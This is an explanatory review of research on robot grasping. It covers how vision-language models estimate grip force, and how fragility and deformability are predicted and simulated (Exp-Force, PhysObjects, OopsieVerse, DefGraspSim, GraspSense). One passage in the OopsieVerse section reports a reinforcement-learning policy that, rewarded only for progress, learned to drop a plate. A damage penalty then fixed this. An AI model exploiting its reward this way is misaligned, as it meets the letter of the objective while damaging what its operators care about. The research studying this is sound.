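The robot photographs the new object with a camera on its wrist. A VLM describes the features that matter for gripping, such as size, rigidity and surface. It also receives a photograph taken with the same camera settings for scale, and a description of the gripper's shape and material. A second model converts the picture and description of the object into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar objects getting similar lists. The software compares this list with those of objects the robot has lifted before and picks the closest six or seven. The VLM receives a picture of each, along with its name, description, mass and measured minimum grip force. It then estimates the minimum grip force for the new object, using a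 prompt that contains no friction formula.

The team measured the minimum grip force for 129 grocery and household items by lifting them slowly. Whenever the gripper's soft fingers sensed a slip, the gripper closed about 2 mm further, and the team recorded the force at which slipping stopped. They took the median of three lifts and rounded it up to the next quarter of a newton, because the force sensor is off by about 0.2 N. For 20 objects, a person steering the robot confirmed that weaker grips failed. As in DeliGrasp, the forces are sums over both fingers.

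To test the predictions without a robot, Shang and colleagues split the objects into five groups and predicted the forces for each group using only examples from the other four. The table shows the average error. Zero-shot means the model received the description of the gripper but no examples.

| Model | Zero-shot error | Error with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.86 N | 0.56 N |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.14 N | 0.46 N |
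| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.52 N | 0.43 N |

The examples reduced the error by 60% to 72%, a much larger effect than the choice of model. Relevant examples helped more than randomly chosen objects, and using more than about ten added little. Leaving out the gripper description made almost no difference (at most 0.034 N), evidently because the measured forces already gave the model enough information about the fingers.

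The VLM's own contribution is less clear. The team also trained small networks to predict force from the features of two existing image models, using the same 129 objects. These networks had average errors of 0.50 N and 0.51 N, lower than GPT-5.2 with examples and slightly higher than the Gemini models. The best Gemini result varied by 0.13 N between the five groups, more than its 0.07 N lead over the networks. The VLM did beat a plain average of the forces in its examples, so it did more than copy them. A practical advantage of using the VLM is that a new measurement can be added to the pool of examples without retraining.

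### The cracker box and the champagne glass

Without examples, the models usually recognised the object correctly but gripped it too hard. Shang and colleagues traced the cause by reading the models' written reasoning. For an opened 236 g box of crackers, the model estimated a friction coefficient of about 0.6 and applied the textbook rule, weight divided by coefficient. The box weighs 2.3 N, so the rule gives 3.9 N. The model answered 5.5 N, which would fit an added safety margin of about 40%. The box needed only 2 N, and a grip of 5.5 N crushed it.

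The rule assumes two rigid surfaces pressed flat together. This gripper has fin-ray fingers, which bend around whatever they hold. This enlarges the contact and lets the shape of the grip carry part of the load. The model would have needed a coefficient of about 1.2 to get the right answer for the cracker box from the rule.

No single friction coefficient fits these fingers, because the right value depends on how far they can wrap around each object. In *FORTE*, which used the same kind of finger, a grip of about 0.5 N held an apple weighing 2.27 N. Even if each finger pressed that hard, the coefficient would have to be above 2, so using 1.2 in the rule would still overestimate the force for the apple. Forces measured on similar shapes are therefore a better guide than a table of materials.

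When given examples, the model compared the cracker box with a 612 g box of muffin mix and a 133 g box of toothpaste, both made of similar smooth cardboard. The robot lifted the cracker box without damaging it.

The error was larger for a champagne glass, which needed 1.0 N. The zero-shot estimates ranged from 3.6 N to 7.0 N because the model classed glass as slippery. The highest estimate was seven times the necessary force, on an object that breaks easily. Slipperiness would be a reason to squeeze harder with hard jaws, but not with this gripper. The zero-shot model did better with light and fragile items such as potato chips, for which its estimates stayed close to the gripper's lowest setting of 0.25 N. That was often correct, since the measurements also started at 0.25 N.

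### Fewer hard grips, more weak ones

For the robot test, Shang and colleagues chose 30 objects that were not in the pool of examples and had Gemini 3 Flash predict a force five times for each, with and without examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been slightly more accurate, but its response time varied too much when the service was busy. A person centred each object under the gripper by hand, so the test covers only the choice of force, not where to grasp.

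Without examples, 63% of the 150 forces were appropriate, 34% were too high and 3% were too low. With examples, 87% were appropriate, 1.3% were too high and 11.3% were too low, and the average error fell from 4.0 N to 0.59 N. The 4.0 N error without examples is more than three times what the same model had in the offline test, partly because the model was far off on a few oddly shaped objects.

A force counted as "too high" if it held the object but was more than three times the measured minimum, or more than 4 N above it, even if the object was undamaged. Shang and colleagues argue that such grips are errors because they wear out the gripper and its sensors, and because an object can be more fragile than it looks. But the rule can both overstate damage and miss it. Park and colleagues' simulated egg survives nearly twelve times its minimum force, so the rule would count a grip at four times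 the minimum as an error even though it would not harm the egg. The cracker box was crushed at 2.75 times its minimum, 3.5 N above it, a force the rule classes as appropriate.

The improvement is also less certain than the team's figures suggest, because they tested only 30 objects. They calculated a probability of less than one in a million that the improvement was due to chance, but this treats all 150 grasps as independent, and five grasps of the same object are not. The robot also did not perform every grasp. For example, if an object had been crushed at 5 N, the team did not try larger forces on it. Even so, the number of forces that were too high fell from 51 to 2, which is unlikely to be the result of a lucky choice of objects. Differences between the six categories are much less certain, because each contained only five objects.

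The number of weak grips, in which the robot failed to pick the object up or lost it within a minute, rose from 4 to 17. Accepting more weak grips to avoid excessive force may make sense for an orange, but not for a glass, which breaks when it falls. Among fragile objects weighing more than 100 g, 44% of the zero-shot forces were too high and none were too low. With examples, none were too high and 16% were too low.

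The weak grips in that category were only slightly too weak, since the average error there was 0.11 N. Part of the problem is that Exp-Force predicts the smallest force that works, so an underestimate can cause a slip unless it falls within the small allowance left by rounding up the measurements. By contrast, *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage* reports that people grip 10% to 20% harder than the minimum. The measurements also came from slow, steady lifts, so even a perfect prediction can be too low for an arm that accelerates upward quickly.

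Multiplying every prediction by about 1.3 would probably have prevented many of the weak grips without pushing many others over the limit of three times the minimum. A proportional margin is safer than a fixed one. An extra 0.5 N hardly matters for a full bottle, but a total force of 0.5 N slightly crumpled one of the paper cups in the test.

### Catching a weak grip

Shang and colleagues argue that an initial grip that is too weak should rarely matter in practice, because the robot can also use slip detection. When the estimated force proved too weak and they turned on automatic tightening, the robot grasped the object every time.

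Recovering from a slip depends on the fingers described in *FORTE*. Air channels run through each soft finger, and six pressure sensors read them 2,000 times a second. When an object starts to slip, it usually sticks and slides in quick succession, and the software looks for the resulting vibration. In 310 test lifts of 31 kinds of object, the software never reported a slip that had not happened, and the gripper succeeded 285 times. Without slip detection, a fixed grip of 0.25 N succeeded 163 times.

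It missed some slips. A peeled boiled egg and a smooth box of Pocky biscuits slid out in all 20 attempts because they moved so evenly that they produced no detectable vibration. Some raw eggs and apples rolled out sideways. In one trial, the sensors detected that a can of Pringles was slipping, but the gripper, which receives new commands only 25 times a second, closed too late to catch it. The sensors also react to temperature, so a cold drink could disturb the readings.

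A good first estimate may make such misses less common. *FORTE* attributes them mainly to grips so light that the sliding object barely disturbs the finger. A grip that starts just below the minimum presses harder than one that starts at 0.25 N, so a slip should produce a clearer signal. The gripper also needs to tighten less before the object is secure.

A robot without slip sensors has no such backup. At the rate in this test, it would lose about one object in nine, even with someone placing each object neatly between its fingers. It would do better to grip somewhat more firmly, at least with objects that can withstand it.

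No other group appears to have repeated the Exp-Force experiment, and Shang and colleagues tested it on only one gripper. A laboratory whose gripper has different fingers would have to rewrite the gripper description in the prompt and measure its own grip forces. Measuring the 129 objects took the team about an hour of robot time.

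## Fragility: predicting what will break

Exp-Force predicts only the lower end of the safe force range, while fragility concerns the upper end. An object is fragile if its damage threshold is low compared with the forces needed to handle it. Damage here means cracking, snapping or shattering, while crumpling and bruising fall under deformability.

### Fragile, weak, hard, soft and valuable

In Park and colleagues' benchmark, the simulated walnut survives about 650 times the force needed to lift it, while the egg survives only 12 times. By this definition, the egg is fragile in a gripper and the walnut is not, even though the walnut's shell is brittle and any crack is permanent.

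Whether a potato chip counts as fragile depends partly on the gripper. The chip is weak, meaning a small force breaks it, but it weighs only a couple of grams. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, two fingers can hold it by pressing with about 0.025 N each, or 0.05 N in total. Many grippers can't press that lightly. The lowest setting that Shang and colleagues used, 0.25 N in total, is five times as much.

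Hardness is resistance to scratching and denting, so a hard object can still be fragile, as glass is. Rubber is neither hard nor fragile. Soft objects can also deform easily without breaking, as a pillow does. An object's value affects the cost of a breakage but not how easily it happens. An expensive steel watch may survive a fall that shatters a light bulb.

A yes-or-no label for fragility can mislead, as tempered glass shows. The manufacturer heats the pane and then cools its surfaces quickly, which leaves the outer layers under compression and the interior under tension. Bending must overcome the compression before a crack can open, so the pane withstands far more load than ordinary glass. However, a sharp knock on the edge can start a crack that reaches the interior, and then the whole pane crumbles. A model that labels the pane sturdy correctly predicts that it will survive a hand pressing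 on its face, but fails to predict that a steel finger striking its edge can shatter it.

### Why one number is not enough

A robot's software can represent fragility by assigning a number to each material. *PhyGrasp* (2024), a method for choosing where to grasp, gives each of 16 materials a fragility value, a density and a friction value. From these it computes the largest force that each surface of an object can take. But objects made of the same material can break at very different forces, and so can a single object. Eggs are a well-tested example.

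Engineers at MIT squeezed eggs slowly until they cracked. The force needed was the same whether they pressed on the ends or the sides, according to MIT News' *MIT engineering students crack egg dilemma, finding sideways is stronger*. *Eggs less likely to crack when dropped side-on*, a press release about the same study, gives that force as about 45 N. Park and colleagues' simulated egg failed at 5.05 N, about a ninth of that force, although their shell model came within 21% of the breaking loads measured on half eggshells. Padded jaws should spread the load at least as well as a testing machine does, so the simulated limit is probably lower than a real egg's. If a real egg in a gripper also survives 45 N, it can take about 100 times the force needed to lift it.

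The result changes with the shape of whatever presses on the shell. Liu, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Mechanical Design Principles of Avian Eggshells for Survivability*, pressed on eggs with a ball-shaped tip and found that the shell broke more easily around the middle, where it curves less. A gripper that closes on an egg lying on a table often touches this region. Liu and colleagues also found that an eggshell breaks more easily from the inside than from the outside.

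Contact area has a large effect on whether a given force breaks an object. David Taylor of Trinity College Dublin, quoted in Atlas of Science's *Cracking eggs*, says it is almost impossible to break an egg by squeezing it in the palm of a hand. The palm might spread 20 N over 4 square centimetres of shell. If the same 20 N acts on one square millimetre, as it might at the corner of a metal finger, the pressure is 400 times as high.

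Taylor adds that an egg falls apart once it has a small crack. Strength is the largest stress, or force per unit of area, that a material can sustain without breaking. *Seasonal Variations in the Toughness of Leaves*, a study of plant mechanics, explains that a brittle material can fail well below its strength because a small defect concentrates the stress at one spot. In the standard formula of fracture mechanics, the stress that makes a crack grow is inversely proportional to the square root of the crack's length, so a crack four times as long halves the load that a cup can bear. A robot can't use its camera to distinguish a sound cup from one with a hairline crack on the far side.

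Other differences in condition are not visible. In *Uterine transcriptome analysis reveals mRNA expression changes*, a study of ageing hens, eggs from 42-week-old hens broke at 46.3 N on average and eggs from 72-week-old hens at 36.9 N, although the shells were about equally thick and stiff. How long a load lasts also matters. Glass can survive a brief load that would break it after several days, because moisture slowly lengthens the tiny cracks in its surface.

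### Squeezing and impact

When a robot squeezes an object, its controller sets the force. When the object hits something, the force depends on its speed and mass, and on how far the object and the surface give way. A shell that behaves like a spring of stiffness k stores an energy of F²/(2k) when a force F compresses it. If the shell has to absorb all the energy of a fall, mgh, it survives from heights up to

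h = F² / (2kmg)

where F is the force that breaks it. The eggs from the younger hens weighed 64.4 g and had a stiffness of 74.9 N per millimetre. With a breaking force of 46.3 N, the formula gives a height of about 2.3 cm. This treats the shell as an ideal spring on a rigid counter, so the real figure may well be lower. A robot can therefore hold an egg with a hundredfold margin and still break it by letting go 3 cm above the counter.

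For the older hens' eggs, the same calculation gives 1.4 cm. Their breaking force was only 20% lower, but the safe height falls by almost 40% because it depends on the square of the force. Lower stiffness raises the safe height, because a shell that gives more under the same force absorbs more energy. The MIT engineers found that eggs cracked under about the same force in either position but compressed further when lying on their sides, so they predicted that eggs would survive falls better on their sides. They then dropped 180 eggs. At the height for which the press release compares the two positions, fewer than 10% of the eggs that landed on their sides cracked, and eggs that landed on an end cracked more often.

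*Quality and Processing Behavior of Egg White and Yolk* reports a similar difference between commercial free-range and barn-laid eggs. Both broke at almost the same force, about 48 N, but the barn-laid eggs needed about 26% more of what the study calls energy to rupture completely. This quantity is force multiplied by time, which is proportional to energy only if the press moves at a steady speed.

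A robot handling a breakable object needs at least two limits, a maximum grip force and a maximum speed at which the object may touch a counter, a shelf or nearby objects. A rating such as "very fragile" does not specify either limit.

### Teaching a model what people consider fragile

The earliest large effort to teach VLMs about fragility relied on human opinion. *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Gao, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhysObjects, a dataset built from photographs of household objects. The team recruited 573 online workers to compare pairs of objects and choose the more fragile one, or answer that the two were equal or that the pictures were unclear. The workers judged other pairs by which object was heavier or more deformable. The team used comparisons because people find it hard to put a number on such properties from a picture.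 A fifth of the sampled pairs came from the same category, such as two mugs, so that a model could not rely on the category alone.

The instructions defined an object as more fragile if a person would handle it more carefully to avoid breaking it. This is close to everyday usage, but it also reflects how much people value the object. People take more care with an heirloom vase than with a jam jar, even if the two would break at the same force. Three workers judged each pair, and they disagreed fairly often. All three gave the same answer for 53% of the fragility pairs, compared with 59% for mass and 48% for deformability.

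Gao and colleagues used the workers' answers to fine-tune InstructBLIP, an open VLM. The model takes an image of one object and the question "Is this object fragile?" The object's score is the model's probability of "yes" divided by its probability of "no". If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 for the vase and 0.5 and 0.5 for the mug, the vase scores 4 and the mug scores 1. The predicted probability that a person would call the vase more fragile than the mug is the vase's score divided by the sum of both scores, here 4/5 or 80%. Training adjusts the VLM so that these predictions fit the workers' choices as closely as possible.

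| Property | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fragility | 78.4% | 94.6% |
| Mass | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Deformability | 67.4% | 93.0% |

The test sets were tiny. The fragility set started with 57 pairs, and the team removed those without a clear majority for one object. The percentages fit 37 remaining pairs, in which case the model got 29 right before fine-tuning and 35 afterwards. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 83.8%, which would be 31 of the 37 pairs, when the question used "easily breakable" instead of "fragile", so part of what it had learned was tied to the wording.

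The team then had GPT-4 plan robot tasks and query the VLM about the objects. Across 51 scenarios, 56.9% of plans were correct with the original InstructBLIP and 88.2% with the fine-tuned version. On a real robot arm, the number of successful tasks rose from four to nine out of ten. The team made sure that the movements themselves worked, so these trials measured whether the plan picked the right objects. Only one of the ten tasks mentioned fragility, and it required the robot to move the most fragile object aside. A robot could pick the correct object and then crush it, because the fragility score does not specify how many newtons the object can withstand. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs are not tied to real physical quantities.

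### What newer models know

Few later tests score fragility separately. *PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) gives "Is it fragile?" as an example of a question a robot must ask before it acts, but fragility is not among the twelve properties it covers, which include hardness, thickness, weight and stickiness. A good score on hardness does not show that a system can judge fragility, because a steel spoon and a wine glass are both hard.

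*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) reports fragility separately. Xu gave GPT-4.1 the names of two objects, without pictures, and asked which was more fragile. The model agreed with the PhysObjects labels 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It reached about 84% for mass and 97% for size. The mass comparison used measured weights, but the fragility comparison used people's opinions, so the 81% shows that the model shares common beliefs about what breaks. The test also can't account for damage to a particular object, because no model can tell from the word "cup" alone whether a cup is cracked.

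The models that move robots seem to represent much of this knowledge only faintly. Xu recorded the internal activity of seven VLAs and trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from it which of two objects was more fragile. Using the activity at the words that name the object, the probes picked the more fragile object about 69% of the time and the more expensive one about 80% of the time. In the activity from the camera images, objects of similar price tended to have similar representations, but objects of similar fragility did not.

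After training on robot data, the VLAs' probe accuracy on fragility from words was 10 percentage points lower than that of the VLMs they were built from, the largest drop among the physical properties. Accuracy from camera images rose by 3 points. Robot demonstrations may do little to preserve a model's information about fragility, since the people who record them try not to break anything. A probe can only show that information is present in a simple form, not whether the policy uses it when closing the gripper.

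In *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*, Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour asked GPT-5.2 and three open VLMs to rate the risk of damage from 0 to 10 in 100 generated pictures of something about to hit a robot. All four models gave soft objects the lowest risk of being damaged and gave animals, plants and mushrooms high risks. Their ratings differed for bulky objects such as wrenches and stones, and only GLM-4.6V sensibly rated the risk to these as low.

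Kiemel and colleagues had no measured damage to compare the ratings with, though the ratings look plausible on the whole. The pictures also don't show speed, so the researchers suggest using the robot's speed data, when available, to scale the rating. Simply multiplying the rating by speed would not work well, because doubling the speed quadruples the energy of the impact, and an object suffers no damage until the impact exceeds its limit.

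### OopsieVerse: damage in simulation

A policy can also learn about breakage by trial and error, which is far cheaper in simulation than with real crockery. Most robot simulators, however, leave a plate whole however hard the robot slams it down. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, add a damage calculation to two widely used simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa. Every object starts with a health of 100 and counts as completely damaged at 0. The software handles damage from heat and liquids as well. For mechanical damage, it repeats these steps throughout the simulation:

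1. It reads all the contact forces on the object, and the object's acceleration.
2. It splits each force into a part along the acceleration and a part across it, and adds up the sizes of each kind. When a plate hits a counter, the counter's push slows the plate down, so nearly all of the force lies along the acceleration. When a gripper lifts a glass, the fingers press from the sides while the glass accelerates upward, so the squeeze counts as force across it.
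3. It combines the two sums into one load, α × (force along) + β × (force across). The weights α and β express how sensitive the object is to impact and to squeezing.
4. If the load exceeds the object's threshold, it multiplies the excess by a damage rate and subtracts the result from the object's health. Below the threshold, nothing happens.

An object made of several parts has the health of its most damaged part. The table gives some of the values Balaji and colleagues chose.

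| Object | α (impact) | β (squeezing) | Threshold | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Plate | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Coffee cup | 1.0 | 0.5 | 150 | 1 |
| Box of crackers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 200 | 1 |

Suppose that a gripper lifts a 150-gram wine glass with an upward acceleration of 2 m/s², and that the simulator gives forces in newtons. Friction supplies about 1.8 N in the direction of acceleration. Two fingers each press with force F perpendicular to that direction, and their combined force of 2F is weighted by 0.5, so they add F to the load. The total load is 1.8 + F, and damage begins when each finger presses with about 13.2 N. Exceeding that threshold by one newton removes 100 points, destroying the glass in a single time step. A coffee cup that exceeds its own threshold by one newton loses one point per step and lasts for 100 steps. The damage rate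 separates objects that shatter at once from those that fail gradually.

The benchmark has 32 tasks, 17 in OmniGibson and 15 in RoboCasa, built from 21 designs. In most tasks, a robot can reach the goal quickly but risk damage, or avoid the damage by going more slowly. In some, an object could break, such as when the robot picks up an egg, sets down a plate or pushes a cereal box onto a shelf that also holds a wine glass. Others involve pouring water near a laptop or putting wood on a fire.

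Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia, without training it further on these tasks. Safe completion means the robot finished the task with no damage to anything, including itself.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Attach camera to tripod | 8% | 4% |
| Open microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Pick up scrubber | 28% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Open single door | 92% | 32% |
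| Turn on microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Move item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Turn on stove | 88% | 8% |

On the four RoboCasa tasks, the last four in the table, GR00T averaged 73% completion and 18% safe completion. Another VLA, pi0, completed 17.5%, none safely. These results are little evidence of how either model would handle fragile objects, because apart from the camera, the things at risk in these tasks are mostly doors, knobs, appliances and the robot's own arm. A robot that forces a microwave door open may be just as rough with a wine glass, but these eight tasks do not test that.

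### Training on the damage signal

The training experiments address breakage more directly. People steered a simulated robot through five tasks, half the time with a live display of each object's health. Balaji and colleagues then trained policies to imitate recordings of these sessions. Policies trained only on recordings made with the display, or on a set without the damaging episodes, completed more tasks safely than those trained on all the recordings. In the countertop-wiping task, for example, the policy trained on all the recordings always finished but did so safely only 35% of the time.

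The team also used damage as a penalty in reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. One policy was trained from scratch to put a plate on a counter. When it was rewarded only for bringing the plate closer to its goal, it learned to drop the plate, because that was the fastest way to lower it. With the damage penalty, it set the plate down gently, and safe completion rose from almost zero to over 80%. In the task with the cereal box among the bottles and glasses, the penalty raised an existing policy's safe completion from 13% to only 33%.

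A real arm then had to shelve the cereal box and pour water near a laptop, using two policies trained in simulation for each task. Each kind of policy had 20 trials across the two tasks. The policies trained without damage information behaved unsafely in 15 trials (75%), for instance by knocking over fragile objects or spilling water on the laptop. Those trained with the damaging episodes removed did so in three (15%). The two kinds completed the tasks about equally often, in 70% and 75% of trials respectively. With so few trials the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap in unsafe behavior was large.

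### Are thresholds set by hand good enough?

Park and colleagues calculate a threshold for each grasp from material data. They object that OopsieVerse's damage criteria are manually annotated and do not depend on where the robot grasps the object. OopsieVerse's formula includes forces and their directions relative to the motion, but not the contact area or the location of contact on the surface. Users can set different values for different parts of an object, which can distinguish a cabinet from its door but not the side of an egg from its end. OopsieVerse's threshold also stays the same as an object's health falls, whereas a real cup breaks at a lower force once it is cracked.

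Some of the values look far off. The simulated box of crackers starts to take damage from squeezing when the two fingers' combined force reaches about 250 N, while the opened box in the Exp-Force study collapsed at 5.5 N. The boxes differ, and Balaji and colleagues may have needed a high value because simulated collisions can produce brief spikes of force. Even so, a policy could flatten a real box with a grip that leaves the simulated one undamaged.

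Balaji and colleagues argue that the approximation is practical because accurate fracture calculations need detailed material data that robot simulators lack, while all simulators provide forces and accelerations. A user can copy the values of a similar object and adjust them without expertise in materials, and the same software can then cover more than 1,300 existing household tasks. They concede that the computed damage may differ from real damage, but argue that it is accurate enough to teach safer behaviour.

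In the real-robot shelf trials, the safer policy more often pushed the cereal box towards a paper bag and away from the glasses. It would have learned to do so whether the simulated glass broke at 10 N or at 30 N, because hitting the glass is a bad idea at either value. The trials therefore show that the policy learned which objects to avoid, but they don't show whether the breaking thresholds are accurate. Accuracy matters more when a robot has to pick up the wine glass. If the simulated glass breaks at 13 N per finger and the real one at 8 N, a policy that learned to grip with 10 N will work in simulation but break the real glass.

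Balaji and colleagues suggest that language models and VLMs could fill in the values automatically. To do that, a model would have to output a breaking force in newtons for a particular object and contact. The tests by Gao and colleagues and by Xu show only that models can often identify which of two objects people would call more fragile.

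## Deformability: predicting what will be crushed

Deformability is how readily an object changes shape under force. A glass usually fails by cracking, while a tomato, a milk carton or a paper cup is more likely to change shape and stay that way. Engineers measure the opposite property, stiffness, as the force needed for each millimetre of squeeze. DeliGrasp asked GPT-4 to estimate this value, also called the spring constant. If two fingers each press with 2 N and the object becomes 4 mm thinner, its stiffness in that grasp is 0.5 N per millimetre.

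Stiffness describes how far an object deforms when squeezed, but not whether it recovers. The object springs back when the fingers let go unless it was squeezed past its damage threshold, in which case part of the deformation is permanent.

### Soft but safe, stiff but easily ruined

An object's softness is not a reliable guide to how easily squeezing will damage it. A kitchen sponge is very soft but can be squeezed hard without harm. A ripe strawberry also gives way easily, but a squeeze that leaves the sponge undamaged turns part of the fruit to pulp. A paper cup flexes a little and recovers, but creases permanently if squeezed further. The side of an empty drinks can hardly moves under a light grip, so it seems sturdy, but it dents suddenly under a stronger one. A robot that treated softness as a sign of danger would handle the sponge with the most care and the can with the least.

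Stiffness can also depend on direction. Han gives thin cardboard, plastic cards and aluminium film as examples of objects that are stiff and springy along one grasping direction but can be permanently deformed. A firm pinch on its faces doesn't damage a playing card, but pressing on its edges folds it.

The human comparisons that Gao and colleagues used to train a vision-language model are therefore of limited help here. A model trained to pick the more deformable of two objects will correctly choose the sponge over the can, but a strong grip ruins only the can.

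### Springing back, bruising and buckling

In an elastic squeeze, the material stores energy like a spring and returns it on release. A little give even helps the grip. Beveridge and Nayar (2026), in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, add a term to the usual friction rule:

μF + τA = mg

Here F is the total grip force, A is the contact area, and τ is the extra sideways load that each unit of area can carry. A soft object flattens against the fingers, so A grows quickly and a smaller F is enough. By the standard formula for a ball pressed against a rigid plate, a material one-eighth as stiff produces four times the contact area at the same force. The smaller grip force helps most with light, pliable objects.

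Fruit bruises when pressure ruptures cells under its skin. The skin can stay whole, and the flesh discolours later. Beveridge and Nayar had a robot grip apples, then immediately photographed them under patterned light that reveals irregularities below the surface. A fixed grip of 3 N per finger left signs of damage, and so did a grip calculated from the average properties of apples. A grip that the robot adjusted by touch left none. On a banana, a grip calculated from the average properties of bananas left a bruise that was visible a day later. These pictures are examples, not a count of damaged fruit, but they show why a robot can't rely on a quick look after release to tell whether it squeezed too hard.

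Buckling is a sudden loss of shape in a thin wall. The wall carries its load well while it stays curved, but once a small patch bends inward, that patch supports less, the wall around it has to support more, and the dent spreads. In *Nondestructive Prediction of the Buckling Load of Imperfect Shells*, Abramian, Virot and colleagues (2020) compressed 38 empty mini Coke cans from above. The nominally identical cans, with walls about 0.1 mm thick, collapsed at loads from 761 to 1,108 N, while the theory for a flawless can predicts more than 2,400 N. Tiny variations in shape and thickness account for the difference.

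The team also pushed a small steel ball against the sides of the loaded cans. On a can carrying 592 N, about the weight of a 60 kg person, the wall's resistance peaked at 0.75 N, after the ball had pushed it in by 0.44 mm. Pushing past this peak can collapse the can. The peak is higher under a lighter load, so an unloaded can withstands a firmer pinch. A robot that presses a can down into a crate while holding it by the sides applies both loads at once, so a grip that was safe in the air may no longer be safe.

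### DefGraspSim: computing stress and deformation

A gripper's sensors measure force at the fingertips, but damage depends on what happens inside the material, which simulation can calculate. *DefGraspSim* (Huang, Narang and colleagues, 2021) used the finite element method, which divides an object into thousands of small blocks and computes how each one pushes on its neighbours. It simulated 34 objects, including fruit, bottles and cups, each in four versions ranging from about as soft as skin to as stiff as hard plastic. A two-finger gripper tried 50 grasps on each version, 6,800 in all. In each grasp, the gripper squeezed with a force of 1.3 times the object's weight divided by the friction coefficient, then tried to lift the object.

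Two of the seven measures they recorded bear directly on crushing:

- Stress is the peak value anywhere in the object. If it exceeds the material's yield stress, that spot deforms permanently, as when a fruit bruises or a box creases.
- Deformation is the farthest that any point of the object moved, after subtracting the movement of the object as a whole.

The other five measures cover whether the lift succeeded, how much energy the squeeze stored in the object, how easily shaking or twisting dislodged it, and how much it sagged when turned.

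Stress and deformation usually rose together. However, when the fingers pinched a simulated cup at its base, the base braced the wall and the cup barely changed shape, but stress was high because the fingers touched only a small area. A robot that relies on visible bending would misclassify this grasp as gentle.

Huang and colleagues then looked for warning signs that a robot could measure after squeezing an object but before lifting it. They trained classifiers to tell the worst 30% of grasps from the best 30% using seven simple grasp features, and checked which features mattered most.

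| Shape | Best predictor of stress | Best predictor of deformation |
|---|---|---|
| Block or rounded fruit | Distance from fingers to centre of mass | Distance from fingers to centre of mass |
| Cup | Angle of the grasp to the vertical | How far the fingers closed after contact |
| Flask | Width between the fingers | How far the fingers closed after contact |
| Cylinder, such as a banana | Distance from the contact to the fingertip's edge | Distance from the contact to the fingertip's edge |

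No single feature predicts deformation for every shape. Most features depend on the object's outline and the planned grasp, so a robot with a depth camera could estimate them before contact. The distance the fingers travel after contact requires touch, but it directly measures how much the object gives. It was the best predictor of deformation for the cup and the flask.

The material's stiffness had little effect on how the grasps ranked. A robot can therefore choose where to hold a soft object without knowing exactly how soft it is. It still needs to know the object's stiffness and strength to decide how hard to squeeze.

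In 2022, Huang and colleagues compared the simulator with real objects. Blocks of tofu suffered permanent damage at 2 N and broke in two of three grasps. The breaks ran along lines where the simulated stress exceeded tofu's published breaking stress of about 3 kilopascals. The safe range of grip force for such a material is narrow. Han's touch-based controller capped its grip on raw tofu at about 1.7 N.

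The simulation's weakness with a bleach bottle was that it treated the wall as equally thick everywhere. It ranked two grasps in the wrong order and greatly overestimated how much two others would squash the bottle. When the researchers cut the bottle open, they found that the plastic was 1 mm thick near the neck and 0.85 mm near the bottom, which photographs of the outside would not have shown. Because a sheet's resistance to bending grows with the cube of its thickness, even this small difference makes the thicker part about 60% stiffer.

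Each simulated grasp took two to seven minutes, so a robot couldn't run the method while a person waits for a cup.

### Why a rim can be the strongest or the weakest part

In the simulated cup, which had a plain open lip, side grasps near the lip caused the most stress and deformation. The base keeps the lower wall round, but nothing stops the lip from being squeezed into an oval. The safest grasp squeezed the cup along its height, pressing on the base and across the opening, which is impractical if the cup holds a drink.

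Many real paper cups have a rolled rim that acts as a stiff hoop. This moves the weak zone to the middle of the wall, far from both the rim and the base. Two cups with the same silhouette can therefore need opposite grasps, and the robot has to detect whether the rim is rolled.

Semenyakina, Snegirev and colleagues (2026), in *GraspSense*, built a planner around such differences. It guides a five-fingered hand by means of a force map, which assigns every point on an object's side the largest sideways force it should be able to take without permanent deformation. The software makes the map in four steps:

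1. A language model, Qwen, reads the operator's command and extracts the object, such as "paper cup", and how firmly to hold it.
2. Vision software finds the object in a camera image and reconstructs a 3D model, which it rescales to standard dimensions.
3. The software divides the side of the model into a grid and sends virtual rays through each cell. The distance between the outer and inner surfaces is the wall thickness. Near the edges it uses extra rays, because a ray that misses the inner wall can make a thick rim look thin.
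4. It gives thicker cells a higher permitted force, adds a bonus near reinforced bands, and multiplies the result by a factor for the material.

A separate program proposes 50 grasps for each object. After discarding those that are unstable or unsuited to the task, the planner looks up the permitted force under each fingertip. A grasp's score is the lowest of these forces, minus a penalty if they vary widely between fingers. A grasp with four fingers on the rim of a paper cup therefore scores low if the fifth is on the cup's weak middle.

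| Object | Upper part | Middle or stem | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper cup | Rim, 41.2 N | Wall, 4.8 N | 88.8 N |
| Plastic cup | Rim, 3.7 N | Wall, 0.3 N | 8.0 N |
| Glass goblet | Bowl, 69 N | Stem, 565 N | 989 N |

Without the map, the planner chose to grasp both cups by the wall and the goblet by the bowl, and one or two of the five fingers exceeded the permitted force. With the map, it chose the cups' rims and the goblet's stem, and all five fingers stayed within the limit.

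The map also sets how stiff each finger is after contact. The controller makes each finger act like a spring, with a softer spring at weak spots so that the same positioning error produces less force. In a test with the plastic cup, springs that were too soft let it slip at a peak force of 0.08 N, and springs that were too stiff reached 0.74 N and bent the wall. The map-based setting held the cup at 0.21 N. When the command included "firmly", the peak was 0.29 N, just under the wall's limit of 0.3 N.

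Semenyakina and colleagues ran all of this in simulation with three objects, and they counted a violation whenever a finger exceeded the map's own limit. The results therefore show that the planner stays within the map's limits, but not that those limits are correct. The limits are open to doubt because Park and colleagues' small paper cup failed at 1.79 N per finger, and a total of 0.5 N slightly crumpled one of the cups in the Exp-Force study. Those cups may well have been thinner, but 41 N is a lot for a paper rim.

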